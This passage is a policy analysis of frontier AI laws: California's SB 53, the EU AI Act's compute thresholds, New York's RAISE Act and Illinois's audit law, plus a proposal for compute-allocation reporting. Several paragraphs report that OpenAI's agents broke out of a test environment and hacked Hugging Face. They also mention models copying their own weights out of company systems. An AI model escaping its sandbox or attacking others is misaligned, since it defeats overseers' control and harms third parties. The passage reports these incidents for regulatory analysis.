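In its letter of support, which the committee quoted, Anthropic argued that the leading developers already did most of what the bill required. It said the law would hold them all to these practices, so that competition would not lead them to cut back on safety work and disclosure. This answers the objection that the bill merely repeated voluntary practice. It also means that complying would cost Anthropic little, while the law would prevent its rivals from publishing less.

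Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, this time with the Secure AI Project in place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Wiener presented it as a way for California to show that "safety does not stifle success". According to the Act's findings, some companies' voluntary reports were too inconsistent to inform or protect the public. More than 50 organisations registered support, including the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy, labour unions and the University of California.

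The California Chamber of Commerce softened its position slightly. With CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade association, it opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further, but welcomed the changes already made. The three associations objected mainly to the revenue test. They argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited the Working Group's warning about thresholds based on the developer.

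They were right that the test treats equally capable models differently. But they wrote as if the bill covered only companies with revenue above $500 million, when the amended version also gave smaller frontier developers some duties. They also overlooked the Working Group's advice that a revenue test could suit a rule meant to protect start-ups. The group feared that such tests would catch companies merely experimenting with AI, but that hardly applies here, since a company must first train a model with 10^26 operations. And removing the revenue test would not bring an efficient model like DeepSeek's under the bill if its developer had used fewer operations than that.

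The associations also asked for:

- a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models others have substantially modified;
- less frequent reports on internal use, and stronger protection for the information in them;
- no special whistleblower rules for AI companies;
- at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and more flexibility on the 15-day deadline.

The final Act has no such correction period and keeps the special whistleblower rules. It partly addresses the concern about deadlines by allowing a company to amend its incident report as it learns more.

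The committee's list of supporters and opponents does not include OpenAI, Meta, or the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047. The list is incomplete evidence of their views, since companies can act through trade associations or speak to the governor privately, and the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and three other business groups opposed the bill outright.

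The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 37 to 0 and the weaker final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The first year

The Act took effect at the start of 2026. Its supporters valued it mainly as a source of information. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called it a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence. The public has so far seen only some of that evidence, because companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports, but incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymised annual incident reports in 2027.

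In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused the company of breaking the law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had given no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra.

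OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under a separate internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. That is a reasonable defence on cyberattacks, for which OpenAI published an assessment, but a much weaker one on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework does not cover. The Attorney General would have to bring any case, and three violations could cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

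The dispute shows that outsiders can use the published frameworks to hold a company to its commitments, though this is harder when the relevant information is private. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had criticised the Act for offering no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected the state to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

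A more serious gap appeared when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Under the Act, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and late amendments had narrowed several categories of incident to cases of actual harm. SB 1047 might have covered the hack because its broader definition of an incident did not always require actual harm. Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that the governor should have kept the original draft. A lower compute threshold would have made no difference, since OpenAI was already publishing documents under the Act.

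In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to put the law into practice. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) considered some basic questions still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They wanted California to build up independent evaluation of models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

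The study is closer to a guide from people involved in the law's design than to an outside audit. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the Working Group's report. Cuéllar co-wrote the study before he moved to Anthropic, and another author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom reopened several questions that his veto had seemed to settle, ordering state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). New York and Illinois had meanwhile enacted their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

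### The yearly review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It can recommend a new number or a different measure, such as one based on capabilities. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that only the legislature can adopt the changes.

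The Act requires the department to consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. The department must also consider thresholds used elsewhere and follow any federal definition that fits the Act's purposes. The other criteria, which are close to the Working Group's practical questions, are that developers should be able to tell early and easily whether the law covers them, and that outsiders should be able to check. The need for an early and easy answer favours compute and revenue over capability tests. Compute is harder for outsiders to check, however, while companies do not have to disclose it.

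The department also has to decide what the threshold is for. The Act says the definition should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which implies raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. But the Assembly committee justified the review on the grounds that developers might soon need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, which implies lowering it.

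Any change will also be slow. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so a definition recommended at the start of 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. If training runs keep growing at the recent rate, the largest will be about five times bigger by then.

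## The campaign to raise or keep the EU threshold in 2025 and 2026

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change this threshold by delegated act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature to change the state's. In 2025 Microsoft, France and Germany called for a higher EU threshold. A study for the Commission's research centre recommended 10^26. The Commission had made no change by 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the rules, and it appears to have made none since.

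### Which models are general-purpose

From 22 April to 22 May 2025, the Commission's AI Office consulted companies, researchers and civil society on guidelines for applying the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Guidelines cannot change the 10^25 threshold, because it is in the Act. But the Act gives no compute figure for the lower boundary above which a model counts as general-purpose. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, mentions only models with at least a billion parameters and trained with "a large amount of data".

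The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed a boundary of 10^22 operations for models that generate text or images. The AI Office had looked at four models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 operations to train. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, raised the boundary to 10^23. In a footnote, the Commission explained that academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the earlier examples, and that it no longer thought such models representative of those the Act should cover.

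At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a training run of 10^22 operations costs about $7,000 and a run of 10^23 costs about $70,000, so the change spared many small developers. It also left out some models that fit the recital's description. For example, by the usual formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

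The boundary of 10^23 operations is only indicative. In the Commission's view, a model trained with 10^24 operations just to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it can do only one job. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The AI Office chose compute because it thought benchmarks were too immature for the purpose and wanted a test that small developers could easily apply to their own models.

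### Who answers for a modified model

The guidelines also set out when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The draft and final versions both used one-third, but applied it to different quantities.

In the draft, a company that modified a model became a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute set by the relevant legal threshold. That meant about 3 × 10^21 operations for the ordinary duties and, if the original model posed systemic risk, about 3 × 10^24 for the stricter ones. The company also took on the stricter duties if the original model was trained with less than 10^25 operations but its training and the modification together exceeded that number, however small the modification was.

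The final guidelines drop the second test and set the threshold for modifiers at a third of the compute used to train the original model. A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead.

| Original model | Modification | Modifier's duties in the draft | Modifier's duties in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 5 × 10^24 | Stricter duties | None |
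| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Stricter duties | None |
| 10^24 | 10^22 | Ordinary duties | None |
| 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | Ordinary duties | Ordinary duties |

The European Commission justified the change by pointing out that training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more operations than training a small one. The same modification could therefore fall above or below a fixed threshold depending on the size of the model. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the new level for now.

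The one-third threshold relieves companies that adapt models, but it does little to address the concern of California's Assembly committee that a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it. The Commission has some room to depart from the one-third figure, which is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

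### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to include and what to exclude.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
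| Training of other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training of a stronger model that the new one learns from by distillation |
| | Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |

The rule on synthetic data can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has a model with 400 billion active parameters write 10 trillion tokens of answers, keeps the best tenth, and trains a model with 14 billion parameters on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the two steps take:

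training the small model: 6 × (14 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

writing the answers: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The small model's total is about 8.1 × 10^24, not far below the threshold, and nearly all of it is compute used to generate the answers. Including that compute therefore captures some distillation that a count of training alone would miss. But the total depends on how many answers the developer generated rather than on how much the small model learned from them. As the guidelines are worded, the developer could also reduce the total to 8.4 × 10^22 by publishing the data.

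Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would have preferred to leave synthetic data out of the count. They argued that a developer can reuse such data for many models, just as it can reuse text written by people, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model had produced it. They conceded that a recital of the Act lists synthetic data among the things to count, which left the Commission little choice.

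Under the draft guidelines, a provider would estimate only its pre-training compute before the main run began, because pre-training was still most of the total. Under the final version, it should estimate total compute at that point, including later stages. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must keep tracking its compute even after release. The Commission treats later updates by the same provider as part of the same model, so a model can enter the stricter class months after it goes on sale.

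### Microsoft's request for 10^26

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, directly asked for the higher threshold. Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland, sent it to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). Part of the paper answers a question from the AI Office's survey, so Microsoft had probably given the Commission much the same text.

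Microsoft considered capability tests the best measure of a model but accepted compute for the time being because it offered legal certainty. It thought the other simple measures were worse. The volume of training data is a poor guide to capability without some measure of the data's quality, and the amount invested is even less directly related to what a model can do. Companies had to track compute anyway, for instance to calculate a model's energy use.

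The company wanted the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 by delegated act, ideally before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. It argued that 10^25 would cover less capable models than lawmakers had intended. The Spanish presidency's plan of October 2023 supports this, since it was meant to cover the best models of 2024 and 2025. But 10^26 might have been too high for that purpose, since only one model, xAI's Grok 3, was clearly above it in mid-2025.

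The timetable was hardly realistic, because the ministry received the paper less than six weeks before the August date and Article 97 of the Act gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act.

Microsoft also warned that a compute threshold could miss models that perform very well with relatively little compute. The criticism is fair, but a higher threshold would miss more of them. Microsoft's other remedy was an optional capability test as an alternative to compute. If providers could choose whether to use the test, they would presumably use it to keep models out of the stricter class, and it would not bring in any of the efficient models that the threshold missed.

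The proposed test built on an idea in the draft code of practice, the document that sets out how providers can meet their duties. Under the draft, a provider would not have to repeat its safety work for a "safely derived" model, such as a fine-tuned or distilled version of one that had already been through the process. One condition was that the new model score no higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general capabilities. Microsoft thought it should be enough to score no higher in most of the relevant categories, and suggested six:

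- general reasoning;
- science and mathematics;
- spatial understanding;
- reasoning over long texts;
- autonomy, planning and tool use;
- software engineering.

A derived model could then be no better in the first four and much better in the last two, which matter most for cyberattacks. The draft code's other conditions would have caught some of these cases, because they also required the provider to have no reason to expect a gain in general capabilities or new kinds of risk. But a majority rule suits dangers that may depend on a single ability poorly.

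Microsoft wanted to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data from the count. It wrote that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the portion they keep. The Commission's rule avoids that difficulty by counting the compute for all generated data, although developers still have to keep records of it.

| Microsoft's request | Final guidelines |
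|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 | Still 10^25, which guidelines could not change |
| Optional capability test | No separate route, but benchmark results can help rebut the presumption |
| No count for synthetic data | Only public data is exempt |
| No stricter duties for small modifications that take a model past 10^25 | Adopted |
| Flexibility in estimating compute | A 30% margin of error, where the draft had mentioned 5% |
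| Restrictive licences, such as Llama 4's, not to count as open source | Largely adopted, with room for some safety restrictions |

Microsoft may have had little influence on these results. The AI Office received advice from many others, including the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts.

### France, Germany and the experts

In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. His report appeared five weeks after Microsoft's paper reached the German ministry, but that is weak evidence that the paper had any influence. Both governments had already opposed any binding rules for such models in November 2023.

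Their complaint was stronger in 2025 than it had been then, because computing had become cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's prices, renting enough computing for 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million. The Future Society had estimated that complying at that level would cost nearly €1 million, roughly 15% of the rental bill. Its estimate was for stricter rules than the EU adopted, and developers have other costs besides computing. Still, a start-up can cross the threshold by spending $7 million on computing, so the rules are no longer limited to the largest companies.

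Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned of extreme risks from AI, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows providers to rebut the presumption, and twelve days earlier the guidelines had explained how. A provider has to show, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason for an exemption, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

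Under this procedure, the Commission compares the model with its rivals at the time of the notice. A model that is among the best at that point enters the class, and the guidelines describe no way for it to leave when newer models overtake it. They provide for later reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated itself. A new mechanism for removing overtaken models could fill this gap. Without one, the class will gradually accumulate old models even if the threshold suits new ones.

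Erben and colleagues made the most detailed case for raising the threshold to 10^26. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the regulator could examine each one properly. They thought 10^25 already covered previous-generation models that probably posed no systemic risk. They recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covered, how much recent models had improved and how far algorithms had reduced the compute needed. Regulators would also publish projections of future thresholds, so that a change would not surprise a developer in the middle of a training run.

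Their recommendation depends on that purpose. They wrote that it was unclear where the threshold should be, and that 10^25 might be reasonable if the aim were to cover a broader range of models. They also listed better algorithms as a reason to lower it. But a lower threshold would cover many old models, so they preferred to deal with capable small models by other means, such as designation.

A threshold of 10^26 also would not have met Erben and colleagues' own target for long. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 24 models would exceed it by the end of 2026. Erben and colleagues also gave an example of an automatic rule, which would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, the same fraction Kumar and Manning suggested. With Grok 4 as the largest run, that rule would give about half of the 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommended.

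The study does not represent the Commission's position. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote it, had earlier helped to make the case for compute thresholds. Bengio also favoured a revision, so support for one came from some people worried about severe risks as well as from companies. In 2023, The Future Society and the law professor Philipp Hacker had wanted a lower threshold of 10^24.

### What a threshold of 10^26 would release

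If the threshold rose to 10^26, providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer have to notify the Commission or carry out the stricter safety duties. They would have only the duties that apply to every general-purpose model under the Act. At least 31 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would have left the stricter class, unless the Commission kept them there on other grounds. The equivalent figure for the end of 2026 would be about 50 of 77, based on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts.

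Open models would gain more, because those outside the stricter class are also exempt from most of the documentation requirements. Llama 3.1 405B might not qualify for this exemption, because Meta's licence requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users, and the European Commission does not accept licences with such a condition as open source.

Raising the threshold would not legally exempt the most capable models, because Article 51 defines the stricter class by capabilities. The threshold mainly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to act first. A provider whose model is above it must notify the Commission and then argue for the model to be excluded from the stricter class. If the model is below it, the provider has no duty to notify, and the Commission has to identify the model and gather the evidence.

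That difference matters for efficient leading models, because on Epoch AI's figures a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4. The Commission would be unlikely to overlook a model as prominent as GPT-5, but it might not receive the notice that providers must now give before training ends. Its staff would also have to spend time making the case that a model poses systemic risk, whereas now the provider has to rebut that presumption. A higher threshold would therefore address Microsoft's complaint about older and weaker models, but the Commission would get information later about some of the best ones.

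A better exit procedure would free older models from the stricter class without this drawback. The Commission could keep 10^25 as the point at which providers give notice, and let them apply to take models out of the stricter class once those models had fallen well behind newer ones. Providers would still have to pay to apply, and the Commission would have to read the applications, so this would work only if the required evidence were simple, such as a few benchmark scores.

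### From briefing to enforcement

In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief the member states in September on updating the threshold. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its broader effort to simplify EU digital law. It could change the threshold on its own initiative, but amending the Act would have reopened negotiations with the Parliament and the Council.

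A review of the compute threshold was still among the Commission's priorities the following February, according to an internal note seen by MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The top priority was a measure on how the Commission would conduct investigations and set fines. The criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, and it was unclear whether the Commission would adopt them in 2026. Those criteria would matter more if the threshold rose, since the Commission would then rely more on designating models itself.

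By April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. He saw the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies. Delaying the decision could itself create uncertainty, since a provider planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations could not tell whether the stricter duties would still apply when the run finished.

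An October update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026. The amended text kept the threshold at 10^25, so enforcement began on 2 August with the number that negotiators had agreed in December 2023. The AI Office can now demand information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, have a model recalled from the market and impose fines. If a provider fails to report a model above the threshold, the Commission can place the model in the stricter class itself and fine the provider.

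The European Commission's early approach was cautious for a body that Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, described as the world's most prominent AI regulator. The AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, and the Commission called these its first tool of choice and expected to intensify them. The dialogues suit an evaluation unit of 36 people, but because they are private, the public learns little from them about whether the duties are working or which models the duties cover.

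Stan pointed out that the new powers arrived days after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. California's law had not required a report of that incident. The EU guidelines are broader and cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its hardware, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. They less clearly cover a model's attack on another company.

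In early December 2026 there was no sign that the Commission had adopted a delegated act on the threshold. It is less clear whether the Commission had designated any models on other grounds, or whether the panel of independent scientists had alerted it to any.

Providers have until 2 August 2027, the next fixed date, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. These include all 33 models on Epoch AI's list that are on sale in the EU. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 before then, most of those models could leave the stricter class before it enforces the duties against them.

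## New York, Illinois and the next California proposal

New York and Illinois now have laws like California's SB 53, and both use its threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's legislature first passed a different definition, which also covered some smaller models trained on the outputs of large ones, but replaced it with California's wording in March 2026. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. In December 2026 a California senator proposed that developers also report each month how they divide their computing among research, safety work and customers.

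### New York's first definition

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores led the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act through New York's legislature, which passed it in June 2025. The text of that version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model in two ways:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million;
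- a model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, at a computing cost above $5 million.

The bill defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The New York State Senate's first version had no $5 million minimum, so it covered distilled models no matter how little they cost to train.

The duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A large developer had to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

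### Governor Hochul's rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The table compares the June 2025 version with the new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

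| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | More than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Covered if training cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that spent $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
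| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul is the only person on record as demanding the rewrite. The National Law Review traces the revenue test to her negotiations. It is less clear who wanted to remove the distillation clause. Her complaint about specificity would apply to the clause, since the bill did not explain how to judge whether two models had similar capabilities, but it may also have been dropped because California's text had nothing like it.

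Supporters of stricter rules have concentrated on audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, blames the loss of New York's audit requirement on months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists audits among the provisions the March amendments removed. But the version the legislature passed in June 2025 contained no audit requirement, so legislators must have dropped it before the bill reached Hochul. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says audits were in the bill as introduced and predicts that safety advocates will ask for them again. Safety groups seem to have given the distillation clause much less attention.

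The change in definitions extended the law to some models that the original cost test would have excluded, since 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024. It also reduced the duties of some developers. Birch, the invented start-up with $60 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would have spent about $140 million on computing, so the original bill would have given it every duty. Under the amended law, as in California, it has only a few basic duties.

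The amendments also narrowed which incidents developers must report. The original bill covered an escape of a model's weights or a failure of important controls if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended law copies California's definition, which covers most losses of control only if they cause death or injury. The original bill was due to take effect in March 2026, 90 days after becoming law, and might have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer.

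### What happens to distilled models

The amended law covers a small model trained on a large model's outputs only if the small model's own training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, exceeds 10^26 operations. The computing used to produce the large model does not count. The Center for Data Innovation cited New York's change when it criticized fixed thresholds in August 2026.

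The original clause would have closed less of this gap than it appears to. Cedar, the invented company with $40 billion in revenue, trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations on the outputs of a much stronger one. That training would have cost about $14 million, enough for Cedar's model to count as a frontier model if the stronger one did and the two were similarly capable. But Cedar would have had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models, about seven times as much. The clause would mainly have affected leading developers that distil their own models into cheaper versions. They would have needed a safety protocol for each version and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk.

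The $5 million minimum also excluded very small models. At the same prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. To use that much compute, a model with 14 billion parameters would have to train on about 85 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The bill counted only the cost of the final training run, so spending on generating training data with the larger model would not have brought the smaller one under the law. The EU's guidelines count the compute used to generate such data unless the developer makes the data public.

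Removing the clause therefore made little difference to outsiders who copy a leading model cheaply, but it mattered more for the small models of companies that already had to comply. To cover outsiders, the clause would have needed a lower spending threshold for distilled models and a way to measure how much of the larger model's ability the smaller one had acquired.

### Illinois adds audits

In May 2026, the Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, by 52 to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent (2026), citing NBC News. Representative Daniel Didech was one of the lawmakers behind the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

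According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. It also strengthens companies' internal channels for whistleblowers and stops local governments from regulating AI. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for these audits.

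OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it feared a patchwork of state laws. SB 315 resembles laws OpenAI already had to follow and, unlike SB 1047, does not ban the release of dangerous models.

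The companies and safety groups also helped shape the audit. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. These amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect companies' confidential information. Another amendment confirmed that private citizens could not sue under the Act.

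Safety experts told WIRED that the bill would be the country's leading check on the major AI companies (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). They may be right, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the audits as a test of whether companies follow their own standards. An auditor could have helped settle the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had not assigned the risk tiers it promised. But a company with a vague framework would find an audit easier to pass, and the developer chooses the auditor. Audits would also miss a company that had wrongly decided it was below 10^26 operations, because it would not hire an auditor.

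### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
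| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

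All three laws require faster warnings to the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury; California and New York set a 24-hour deadline.

The shared definitions let a company use much the same compliance programme in each state. They also let a company with an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations avoid all three laws.

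New York's law does more to reveal which companies it covers. From 2027, a large frontier developer must file a statement naming its main owners, offices and contacts before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. It must also help pay for the new office. Cooley notes that the office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Outsiders could then notice if a company was missing, but they would still need to know how much compute it had used to tell whether it should have filed. The office can consider additional reporting requirements without a new statute, so it might be able to ask for that figure. Illinois also requires disclosure statements and fees.

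The common threshold may not last. On 7 December 2026 California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and place outside evaluators inside companies. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's reading of the new bills, AB 1 would also lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, matching the EU's. Based on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026, the change would roughly triple the number of models above the threshold, though it would probably add far fewer companies.

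### Reporting how developers divide their compute

A government learns little from a training threshold about what a company does with the rest of its computing. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted the Commerce Department to ask what share of each large cluster's time went to training. A newer proposal would make developers account for all their computing, including experiments and the work of AI agents inside the company.

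The researchers Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen published a detailed version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on 17 November 2026. Under their plan, a company first logs the GPU-hours each job uses, along with details such as who started it and which code, data or model it involved. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Because some chips are faster than others, the company converts the total into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of hours on Nvidia H100s.

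It then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose. Dean and Larsen give this invented example:

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
| Idle machines | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development, including safety work | 4% |

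The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of its method and likely errors. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks and later move them to financial filings or another channel with stronger penalties for false statements.

Their larger aim is to slow, or "pace", AI development by moving computing from research to other uses. In their example of a paced company, 20% of computing goes to research that improves capabilities and 51% goes to customers. Rivals and governments could use the reports to check whether a company had made such a shift.

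The hardest part is deciding what counts as safety work, because an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, but they acknowledge many edge cases. To discourage mislabelling, the company would describe a random sample of about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If a fiftieth were, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong.

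Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to evade it, for example by running experiments on computers outside the log or describing capabilities research as safety work. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of total computing, the reports could reliably show a fall in capabilities research from 66% to 20%, but they would be much less useful for checking a promise to devote 5% to safety.

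### How this differs from a training threshold

A training threshold applies to the total compute used to train one model, and a developer crosses it once for that model. An allocation report has to be repeated and covers all the compute a company uses over a set period, including the experiments and inference that a training count leaves out.

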